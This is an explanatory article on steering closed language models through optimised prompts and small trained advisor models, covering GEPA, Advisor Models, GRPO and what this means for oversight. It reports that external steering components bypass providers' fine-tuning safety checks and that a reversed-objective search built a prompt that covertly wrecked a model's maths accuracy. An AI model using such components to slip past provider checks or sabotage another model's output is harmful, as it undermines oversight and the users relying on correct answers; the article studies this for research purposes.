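# Steering closed language models with externally trained prompts and advisors, and what this means for oversight

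## What does it mean to steer a model whose weights cannot be changed?

Users of a closed language model can only send it text and read the text it returns. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, which the company running the model keeps on its own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their strongest models this way. Steering a closed model means changing its behaviour through the text it receives, without changing its weights. People have long written such text by hand, but training or automated search can instead produce a *steering component*. This may be a single passage of text or a second, much smaller language model that writes new instructions for every task.

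A firm might use a closed model to answer tax questions, giving it each client's tax profile and the official filing instructions and asking what the client owes or will get back. When the model makes mistakes, the firm cannot change its weights to fix them, but it can add a small model of its own. The small model reads the profile and writes a few sentences of advice, perhaps a reminder to check one deduction before another, and the closed model works out the figure with that advice in its prompt. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on a benchmark of tax problems. The share of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on a test set of only 25 cases.

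### The loop and its notation

The *prompt* is all the text that a model receives with a request. It often includes a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions that the firm places before the client's message and that the client usually doesn't see. In the tax service, the system prompt might tell the model to act as a tax preparer and to finish with one figure. The small model's advice is also text in this prompt.

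A *reward* is a number that scores a finished output. In the tax experiment it was 1 for the right figure and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide breaks the cycle into sampling, grading and updating: the model produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and a small change to the weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. With a closed model in the loop, the cycle runs like this:

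1. The component reads an input *x* and produces an instruction *a*.
2. The closed model reads *x* and *a* and produces an output *y*.
3. The reward function scores the output, *R*(*x*, *y*).
4. The update changes the component's weights, *θ*, and nothing else.

Written as one objective, training looks for the *θ* that makes the average reward as large as possible:

max over *θ* of E[ *R*(*x*, *y*) ], with *a* drawn from π_θ(*a* | *x*) and *y* drawn from *M*(*y* | *x*, *a*)

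Here π_θ is the component, *M* is the closed model, and E is the average over the tasks and over the randomness in both models' answers. *M* appears in the formula but does not depend on *θ*, so it is part of the environment during training. The trainer needs its outputs but not its internal workings.

The reward scores *y*. The basic objective has no term for whether *a* is true, sensible or easy to follow, so false advice that leads to more correct tax figures counts as good advice. A trainer who wants readable or honest instructions has to add that requirement separately.

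### What each level of access allows

*BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of adapting a model by what an outsider can access. White-box access covers the weights and the output probabilities, grey-box access covers only the probabilities, and black-box access covers neither. These are the probabilities that the model assigns, at each step, to every possible next *token*, the word or piece of a word in which it reads and writes. Training that the provider runs on a customer's behalf fits badly into this scheme, because the weights change but the customer never sees them, so it has its own row below.

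| Access | What an outsider can change | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black box) | The prompt, and any settings the provider still honours | The output text |
| Text with token probabilities (grey box) | The prompt, and the choice of each next token, by mixing in another model's scores | The output text and how likely the model found the tokens |
| Provider-run fine-tuning | The weights, but only indirectly, through training examples or a grader | The tuned model's outputs, some training metrics and the result of any provider checks |
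| Full weights | Everything, including the numbers that pass between the model's layers | Everything, though seeing the numbers is not the same as understanding them |

Grey-box access, which includes the model's output probabilities, makes proxy-tuning possible, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues review. The outsider trains a small model for the task and keeps a copy without that training. At each token, the outsider adds the difference between the two small models' scores to the large model's scores. The large model then behaves somewhat as if it had received the training. But many providers withhold the probabilities. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that the leading closed models no longer supplied them, and Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, raise the same problem for prompt-search methods that depend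 on them.

Providers can also narrow text-only access. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, generally available since July 2026, ignore the customer's setting for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They also reject any request that ends with a turn by the model, so customers can't write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue it.

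A related technique, the adapter built by Sun and colleagues, steers a closed model by scoring its outputs instead of writing instructions. The closed model proposes several versions of the next sentence, a small trained model with 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights scores them, and the closed model continues from the best ones. The adapted output follows *p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_LLM(*y* | *x*) · exp(*g*(*x*, *y*)), where *g* is the small model's score. The adapter can only select from sentences the closed model proposes, whereas an instruction can make the model write something it would hardly have produced otherwise.

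### Why soft prompts do not fit through a text interface

Someone who holds the weights can also optimise the prompt as numbers. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table, and the layers above work on these vectors. A *soft prompt* skips the lookup. Training chooses its vectors directly and places them ahead of the user's text, and they need not match any entry in the table.

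A customer with text-only access cannot submit such a vector, because the interface accepts only characters and the provider's servers look up the corresponding vectors. A vector that lies between the entries for "deduct" and "exempt" cannot be written as text. Replacing it with the nearest word gives the model a different input, which may have a quite different effect.

Training a soft prompt is also difficult for an outsider. The usual method is to run the model forwards, measure the error, and then work backwards through every layer to learn how each input number should change. Sun and colleagues point out that prefix tuning and similar methods need the internal weights and the complete backward pass. They also describe methods that search by trial and error instead of using the backward pass, but these still require the outsider to have access to the numerical input.

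So a component that steers a closed model must do it in text, which is fortunate for oversight. Asawa and colleagues call soft prompts uninterpretable and offer natural-language advice as the readable alternative. However, the interface ensures only that *a* is a string of characters that somebody could store and look at. What the string means to a reader may not match its effect on the model.

### What the providers offer for their current models

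Providers of closed models sometimes let customers change the weights indirectly, through fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples or a grader, and the provider continues the model's training. Sun and colleagues objected that customers of these services could adjust only a few settings and learn little else about the process, had to hand over sensitive data such as health records, and paid far more than for ordinary use. By late 2026, the more pressing difficulty is that providers offer no fine-tuning for many of the newest models.

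OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to its published timetable, the platform closed to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only three models that can be trained on example answers, all from the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025. The smallest had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. The other two shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use the resulting model for only about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for o4-mini, which also had an October shutdown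 date. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page also lists o4-mini, with jobs pausing automatically once they have cost $5,000.

The public can fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but only an old model is available. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, is still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, alongside Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models. Anthropic has since released newer models, up to Claude Opus 5.5.

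By contrast, Google Cloud offers tuning from example answers, from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by reinforcement learning. On September 15, 2026, according to its release notes, it previewed a console page where customers can set up reinforcement learning jobs for Gemini models and test their reward functions before starting a job. Google's frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available in October, but the announcement did not mention tuning.

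Google's reinforcement service is the closest equivalent to an external advisor. The model samples several answers, up to 16 reward functions score them (some of which may be the customer's own code), and the update changes a small set of added weights called an adapter. This is the same four-step loop, but the trained part sits inside the closed model and produces no instruction that anyone could read. The customer also does not get a copy of the tuned model. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the model goes to an endpoint in the customer's project, an address to which the customer sends requests.

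Training run by the provider includes a safety check. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, from harassment to advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any of them. An external component skips this check because its owner submits no fine-tuning job, so the provider has no trained model to test before the service opens. The provider still receives the prompts and can act on what it finds in them. If customers who lose access to fine-tuning switch to external components, what they train will no longer be tested this way.

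### From one fixed text to many instructions

Steering components differ mainly in how often they write. The simplest writes once. A *fixed optimised prompt* is the text that scores best on average over a set of sample tasks, and the operator then reuses it for every input. Ramnath and colleagues define it formally. In the notation above, with *f* as the measure of success, it is

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of E[ *f*( *M*(*a* ⊕ *x*) ) ]

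where ⊕ means joining the two texts together. No exact solution is practical, since the number of possible texts explodes with their length, and real methods settle for a good candidate. Once the search is over, the deployed component is only a text, and a person can read all of it.

A per-input *advisor* writes a new *a* for each *x*. In the tax service, it would write different advice for a client with a small business than for a client with a pension. Asawa and colleagues also built a version in which the closed model drafts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the closed model revises it. They used this version for the tax problems, reasoning that an advisor can do less harm when it is responding to a draft.

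Longer jobs call for a multi-step advisor, which sees what has happened so far and intervenes again. Asawa and colleagues used one to steer models that repair software, and it wrote a new note after every five actions. With the trained advisor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed about 26 actions per repair, so the advisor wrote around half a dozen notes each time. In another variant, the closed model decides when to ask for advice.

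An *orchestrator* instructs several models at once. It might send the income section of a tax return to one model and the deductions to another, and have a third check the sum. If the reward depends only on the final figure, it does not show which instructions helped or hurt the result, and a reader would need the whole exchange to find out.

### The parties, and what is opaque to whom

Such a service involves five parties. The *provider* runs the closed model. The *component supplier* trains the steering component and may be a separate company, though in the tax example the firm trained its own. The *operator* is the firm that combines the two and offers the service to the public. The *user* is the client asking about a refund. An *outside auditor*, perhaps a regulator or a hired examiner, starts with none of the pieces and must ask for them.

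The answer to a client's question depends on two sets of weights, which are opaque for different reasons. Only the provider can access the closed model's weights. The advisor's weights belong to whoever trained it, who can copy, test and alter them, but having access to the weights doesn't make them easy to interpret. One advisor in the experiments started as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will tell the next client. If a separate company supplies the advisor and keeps it private, the operator cannot even inspect the weights. A fixed optimised prompt avoids this second source of opacity because the closed model is then the only trained model in the service.

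The instruction *a* passes between the two sets of weights as text. Anyone with a copy could in principle read it without inspecting either model, unless the parties encrypt it in transit.

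## How is a single prompt optimised for a closed model?

To find a fixed optimised prompt, an operator needs a set of example tasks and a way to mark the answers. The tax firm could use old client profiles for which it knows the correct figure. The score of a prompt *a* on *n* such examples is its average mark:

*J*(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ *μ*( *M*(*a* ⊕ *x*ᵢ), *m*ᵢ )

Here *m*ᵢ holds what the marker needs to mark example *i*, such as the correct figure, and *μ* returns a number from 0 to 1. The search looks for the text with the highest *J*, in the hope that it will do as well on new clients. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget of at most *B* *rollouts*, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the marking.

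A closed model does not provide a gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each number. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts anyway. Swapping one word may have no effect or may ruin the prompt, and the operator has to run the model to find out.

The operator also cannot try every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ instructions of just 20 tokens. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring one candidate means running the model on hundreds of examples. One of the larger searches by Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts, enough to score only about 22 prompts on all 300 of its validation examples. With so few attempts, the operator needs good candidates, and since 2022 these have usually come from another language model.

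### The first methods

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, has a language model propose instructions, scores them, keeps the best and samples again. *Large Language Models as Optimizers (2023)* introduced OPRO, which also shows the proposing model the best instructions so far and their scores, and the model tries to improve on them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, OPRO scored its candidates on 3.5% of the 7,473 training examples and ran for 200 steps by default. Accuracy rose overall, with a few sudden jumps.

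Lin and colleagues describe both methods as close to search on an aggregate score. Such a search uses each prompt's overall score, such as 71% or 74%, but not which questions the model got wrong or why.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes use of the mistakes themselves. It divides the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and starts a pool containing only the operator's first prompt, the *seed*. It then repeats these steps:

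1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three examples from the feedback set.
2. A feedback function marks each run and, where it can, adds an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. A second language model, the *reflection model*, reads the prompt, the marks, the explanations and the *traces*, which record the reasoning, tool calls and outputs of each run. It diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
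4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the score improves.
5. A revision that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation example.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. Step 5 uses most of the rollouts. If the service uses several prompts in sequence, GEPA revises them in turn. With a closed model, the traces contain only what the interface returns.

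The reflection model is instructed to write down specialised facts from the feedback, because the steered model may not have them later. This makes the prompts long. In a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the seed prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, including a tip to search for the wider region if the question is about that region and the first search found the population of a small parish.

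GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise is less obvious. Suppose the tax firm has three prompts and four validation clients, and marks each return by the share of its lines that are correct:

| Prompt | Wages | Pension | Small business | Rental income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

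GEPA keeps the prompts that score highest in at least one column, except any that another prompt matches or beats in every column. A leads in three columns and C in one, so GEPA picks A for revision three times in four and C once in four. It never picks B, although B's average is far above C's. A search that always revised the best prompt would work only on A. But C probably contains something useful about rental income that the other two lack. If a revision of C kept that and raised the scores for the other three clients to 0.8, its average would be 0.825, well above A's. GEPA chooses the final prompt by average score, so C itself would not reach the public.

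Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. The rule raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 points for always revising the best prompt and 5.11 for revising prompts from a short list of the best.

An operator who has only an overall figure, such as the share of users who complain, cannot use GEPA in this form because there are no individual failures to read. Lin and colleagues designed a method for that case. A language model names a few features on which the prompts differ, such as how firmly they fix the answer's format, and rates each prompt on them. A statistical model then estimates which untried combination of ratings is worth testing, and the language model writes a prompt to match. With 30 scored prompts per search, the method did best overall on ten tasks against four rival methods given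 the same figures, though the steered model was the small Llama 3.1 8B.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

The title of the GEPA paper claims that prompt search can outperform reinforcement learning. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which makes several attempts at each task and adjusts the weights to favour those that score above the group's average. This requires access to the weights, so they ran the comparison on Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task. The scores are percentages on test examples that neither method had used:

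| Task | Seed prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: exact rules about the form of an answer | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: finding the articles that bear on a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an untrusted model without leaking personal data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
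| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of six tasks, by 19 points on HotpotQA but by less than one on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, a difference of nine answers out of 150. The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its final prompt, which scored just 1.71 points above the seed prompt. Over the whole search, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

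The comparison was also uneven because GEPA's reflection model could read which documents the system had missed, while GRPO learned only from the numerical score. GEPA is designed to use this richer feedback, which is an advantage for operators who have it. But the result is weaker evidence about tasks where the only feedback is right or wrong. Most of the GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, though a check on HoVer that trained all the weights found a similar gap.

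GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a closed OpenAI model, on the same six tasks from 53.03% to 65.22%, at a total cost of $86. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that searches over worked examples as well as instructions, reached 58.67%. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B averaged 62.03% on GPT-4.1 mini, so an operator may be able to do much of the search on a cheap open model.

The biggest gain on GPT-4.1 mini was on HotpotQA, from 38% to 69%. Another optimiser, *FAPO (2026)*, achieved a similar gain on the same model and dataset with two simple rules. A rule to keep answers short raised validation accuracy from 39.2% to 65.7%, because the marking accepts only an exact match and the model had been wordy. A second rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. A 30-point gain can therefore come mostly from putting answers in the form that the marking accepts. *FAPO* attributed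 the remaining failures to documents that the system had not retrieved, which further changes to the prompt's wording were unlikely to fix.

The loop will also optimise for a harmful goal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring and used GEPA to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME-2025 while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

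### When the first prompt is defective

GEPA can also make a prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran it on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B as the steered model and Qwen3-8B as the reflection model, starting from what they describe as GEPA's official seed prompt. Accuracy fell from 23.81% before optimisation to 13.50% after it.

The seed prompt put the final answer in the first output field and the working in the second. A language model writes from left to right, so the working came too late to improve the answer. Liu, Xia and colleagues swapped the two fields by hand, and accuracy rose to 85.59% without any optimisation.

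The reflection model never identified this fault. It responded to wrong sums by recommending step-by-step work, more careful arithmetic or clearer formatting, and every revision kept the fields in the same order. GPT-4o-mini also missed the fault when used as the reflection model, but final accuracy was 23.43%, only slightly below the seed's. The drop to 13.50% therefore depended on the choice of reflection model, but accuracy failed to recover with either one. GEPA also made little progress when it started from a single plain sentence, raising accuracy only from 20.67% to 21.68%.

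The proposed repair, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. In each round, one language model suggests three labelled possible causes of failure, mostly from a list of common faults that people wrote in advance. A second model writes one revision for each cause. VISTA tests all three revisions on a few examples, keeps the one that helps most, and records its label so a person can later see which diagnosis led to which change. In one round out of five, VISTA instead starts again from a blank prompt. Starting from the defective seed prompt, it reached 87.57%.

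Nearly all of that recovery depended on the list. When the first model had to invent every cause itself, accuracy was 22.97%. The list includes faults in a prompt's structure, so the human authors had supplied the kind of idea that the reflection model lacked. Operators have much less protection against faults outside the list. The final score is only two points above the score from the manual swap, which suggests that someone should read the seed before paying for a search.

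It is less clear how far GEPA's failure generalises. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also started from a deliberately poor GSM8K prompt, though they worded it differently and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reflection model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the steered model, GEPA raised the score from 32.6% to 96.8%. With Qwen3 32B as the steered model, GEPA reached only about 35% while their own method, ESPO, reached 91.4%, so a strong reflection model evidently isn't enough by itself.

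### Lucky winners and swollen prompts

A search that compares many prompts on the same few examples will sometimes crown a lucky one. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much luck to expect. If *k* candidates are really no better than the seed, the best of them will still appear to gain about

(*σ* / √*n*) · √(2 ln *k*)

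where *n* is the number of validation examples and *σ* measures how much the difference between a candidate and the seed varies from one example to the next. The formula is rough, since it treats the candidates as independent when each is a revision of another.

In one GEPA search on HotpotQA, with nine candidates, 100 examples and *σ* = 0.181, the formula gives an expected gain of 3.8 points from luck alone. The winning prompt gained only 1.3 points in validation, which luck could easily explain, and it scored 0.8 points below the seed on new questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the validation gain was 6.0 points, compared with 3.4 expected from luck, and most of it survived on new problems. An operator who reports only the validation score cannot tell these two cases apart.

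The prompts also tend to grow. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts averaged 1,878 characters over seven tasks, against 1,004 for their own method, ESPO, which scored 3.76 points higher on average. This was not an independent comparison. They attribute the growth to small samples, because a reflection model given three errors at a time keeps adding rules for the latest ones. ESPO first sorts all the errors into a few patterns, and some of its revisions only merge or delete rules. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise how short GEPA's prompts are, but they compare them with MIPROv2's, which include whole worked examples.

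### Do the gains shrink as models grow?

Much of the early evidence for prompt optimisation came from small models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods older than GEPA on two large models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two classification tasks, the average improvement was 0.86% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.16% for Gemini. On summarising dialogues and simplifying sentences, it was 1.04% for DeepSeek V3 and 2.03% for Gemini. These figures are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 56.0% to 56.6% counts as 1.1%.

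They then ran one of the methods, EvoPrompt, on models of several sizes. On SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews, the gain was 12% for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, 5.9% for the version with 72 billion, and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. They explain that the optimised prompts mostly replaced words with synonyms or added hints, such as that a text was a news article. These hints help a small model more because a large one can already work them out. The study did not include reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

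Later results only partly agree. GEPA gained more on GPT-4.1 mini (12.19 points) than on the weaker Qwen3 8B (9.62). In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues reported tests of GEPA on two recent reasoning models. On MATH-500, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, and for Qwen3.8-27B it returned the seed prompt. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size, because the models come from different families.

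Giummarra and colleagues offer a better concept, *headroom*, which is the best score that any text could produce minus the score of the operator's current prompt. No optimiser can gain more than that. A larger model often has less headroom because it does well with a minimal prompt. Both of their models already gave short, usable answers on HotpotQA, so the rule that had helped GPT-4.1 mini so much could add little. Their version of the task was also easier, since it supplied the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones. A careful human prompt also reduces headroom. In a pilot that began with a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA found no improvement. The large gains that Liu, Tang and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from starting with prompts chosen because they were bad, including one that told the model to refuse to answer.

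### What one fixed text cannot do

A prompt can hold far less information than a model's weights. GEPA's average prompt in the ESPO tests would fit in two kilobytes, while the weights of Qwen3 8B take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. This comparison somewhat overstates the weights' advantage, because a short prompt can draw on knowledge the model already has. But if the model lacks a skill that nobody can put into a page of instructions, that skill probably has to be trained into the weights. GRPO's win on AIME-2025 fits this idea, though its narrow loss on the other mathematics test does not.

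The other limit is that every client gets the same text. If *s*(*a*, *x*) is the score of prompt *a* on input *x*, then

max over *a* of E[ *s*(*a*, *x*) ] ≤ E[ max over *a* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ]

The left side is the score of the best single prompt, and the right side is the score when each input gets its best prompt. For the three tax prompts above, the left side is 0.70, from using A for every client, and the right side is 0.85, from using A for the first three clients and C for the landlord. A fixed prompt can close some of this gap with conditional rules, such as a paragraph that applies only to rental income, but each rule makes the prompt longer for every other client and covers only cases that came up during the search. To close the rest, the firm needs something that can choose or write the advice from the client's profile alone, since nobody knows the right figure when the client asks.

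## How is a small model trained to write an instruction for each input?

The tax firm has old client profiles and the correct figure for each. It has no record of the best advice for each client, and one would be hard to write because the best advice is whatever makes one particular closed model get that client's figure right. A language model usually learns a new task by copying good examples, so to train an advisor, researchers had to produce examples of good advice or find a way to do without them.

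### Hints, rewrites and borrowed reasoning

Most methods from 2023 and 2024 began by training the small model on examples. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) adds a short hint to each request, such as a list of keywords that the summary of a news article should mention. To build the examples, the researchers extracted keywords automatically and kept those that appeared in the article's reference summary. They then trained a T5 model, with at most 750 million weights, to predict the list from the article alone.

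The copied keywords were not necessarily the ones that helped ChatGPT most, so Li and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT wrote summaries using the small model's hints, and the reward measured how closely their wording matched the reference. From this reward they subtracted a penalty:

*r*(*x*, *a*) = *R*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( π_θ(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*) )

Here π₀ is the small model at the end of the copying stage, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If a hint has become ten times as likely since then, the penalty is 2.3*β*. This discourages the model from writing hints very different from the ones it copied.

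The largest gain came on dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel. A hint there might be to describe the available choices and ask which area the customer prefers. With 80 training dialogues, ChatGPT's combined score rose from 68.4 to 96.7, a relative gain of 41.4%. This score can exceed 100 because it adds a measure of similar wording to the average of two success rates. The copying stage alone raised the score to 82.8, and reinforcement learning supplied the rest, about half the gain.

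Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, used preference data instead. Each record held a prompt, a response that a person or an AI judge had preferred, and a worse response. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for what made the preferred one better. The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights to do the rewriting, using about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on four test sets. Responses to the rewritten prompts won more often than responses to the originals, by an average margin of 22.0 percentage points. With GPT-4 as the steered model, the margin was 10.1 points.

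Cheng and colleagues trained the rewriter only to reproduce ChatGPT's text. During training, they never ran a closed model on the rewriter's output to see whether the response improved. The same rewriter can therefore serve many closed models, but it cannot learn what works on a particular one. It also replaces the user's wording, whereas a hint leaves the request intact.

In *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a small model with fewer than a billion weights writes the reasoning, and a large model with more than ten billion only gives the answer. The small model first learns by *knowledge distillation* (imitating a bigger model's output) and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that scores both the reasoning and the final answer. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, this method gave more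 accurate answers than every alternative tested.

*Matryoshka Pilot* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) extended the idea to long tasks. Its small model breaks a task into steps and guides the closed model through them, using feedback from the environment along the way. It beat the best rival methods by an average of 7.46% on planning tasks, with smaller gains on reasoning and personalisation.

Asawa and colleagues object that both the keyword hints and Matryoshka Pilot require an expert to label examples before reinforcement learning can start, and require the guidance to take a form chosen in advance for each task. The first objection may be too strong for Matryoshka Pilot, since Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ADVISD*, describe its copying stage as optional.

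### Learning from the reward alone

Asawa and colleagues dropped the copying stage. Their method, Advisor Models, starts with an open model that can already follow instructions, such as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and asks it for advice. Training runs the loop from the opening section, with the advisor writing several pieces of advice for each task. These differ because the advisor chooses its words partly at random. The training program puts each piece into its own copy of the prompt, calls the closed model once per copy and scores the outputs. GRPO then changes the advisor's weights to make advice like the higher-scoring pieces more likely.

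One of their experiments shows how an advisor can discover something that nobody tells it. The closed model had to write reviews for named readers, each of whom secretly preferred a certain length. With *L* as the length of the review and *P* as the preferred length, the reward was

*R* = 1 / ( 1 + |*L* − *P*| / *P* )

A reader called Matei wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor said without basis that he liked detailed analysis, and it recommended 500 to 600 words. A 500-word review would earn the advisor a reward of only 0.02, a 20-word review 0.5, and a ten-word review 1. Whenever the advisor recommended something shorter, it scored above the group's average, and the update made that advice more likely. By the end of training, the advisor recommended about 8 to 10 words.

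The loop can only strengthen advice that the advisor happens to write, so the initial request matters. When Asawa and colleagues told the advisor to think about length, it reached a reward of 0.941 after five passes through the examples. Without being told this, it reached 0.749 after five passes and 0.941 after 20. An operator who doesn't know what the advice should be about can still train an advisor, but the training will take longer.

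### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Suppose the tax advisor writes four pieces of advice for one client, and the closed model gets the right figure with the first and the last. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives each piece an *advantage*, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = ( *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G) ) / std(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)

*G* is the number of pieces in the group, and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the average. Here the average is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

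| Advice | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The update makes the wording of advice 1 and 4 more likely and that of advice 2 and 3 less likely. If only advice 1 had worked, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would have received −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

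If all four calls succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the advisor learns nothing from calls that still cost money. Asawa and colleagues avoided some of this waste when they trained an advisor for software repair. They ran the closed model without advice five times on each of 100 training problems and removed the problems it never solved, which left 56.

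The advantages enter an objective that also limits how far each update can go:

*J*(*θ*) = E[ (1/*G*) Σ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ ) − *β* KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the advice's current probability divided by its probability when the advisor wrote it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* = 0.2, raising the probability of a successful piece of advice by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further, so one lucky group cannot change the advisor too much at once. The KL term measures how far the advisor's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the advisor before training. It works like the penalty in the keyword method. When *β* is zero, the only thing keeping the wording close to ordinary advice is that training started there.

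Li and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the expected reward for each task. GRPO doesn't need this network, but it requires several attempts at every task so that it can use their average reward instead.

The rewards are also noisy, because a closed model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the four pieces of tax advice are equally good and the closed model succeeds half the time with any of them. On average, exactly two will succeed in three groups out of eight, and GRPO will then favour those two even though they are no better than the others. Such errors tend to cancel over many updates. Calling the closed model *N* times with each piece of advice and averaging the rewards reduces the noise more directly. This divides the variance due to the closed model's randomness by *N* but multiplies the number of calls by *N*.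 Li and colleagues averaged four ChatGPT outputs per hint in their summary and dialogue experiments. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging but could not afford it, so they scored each piece of advice on a single response.

### Drafts and repeated advice

In the two-step version of Advisor Models, the advisor writes an instruction and the closed model answers. In the three-step version, used in the tax experiment, the closed model writes a draft, the advisor comments on it, and the closed model revises it. This takes two calls to the closed model for every client after deployment. Training requires fewer extra calls because the trainer can collect one draft per example in advance and reuse it throughout.

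In the multi-turn version for software repair, where the advisor writes again after every five actions, the reward had to favour speed without encouraging the closed model to give up early:

*R* = 0 if the repair fails, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40 if it succeeds

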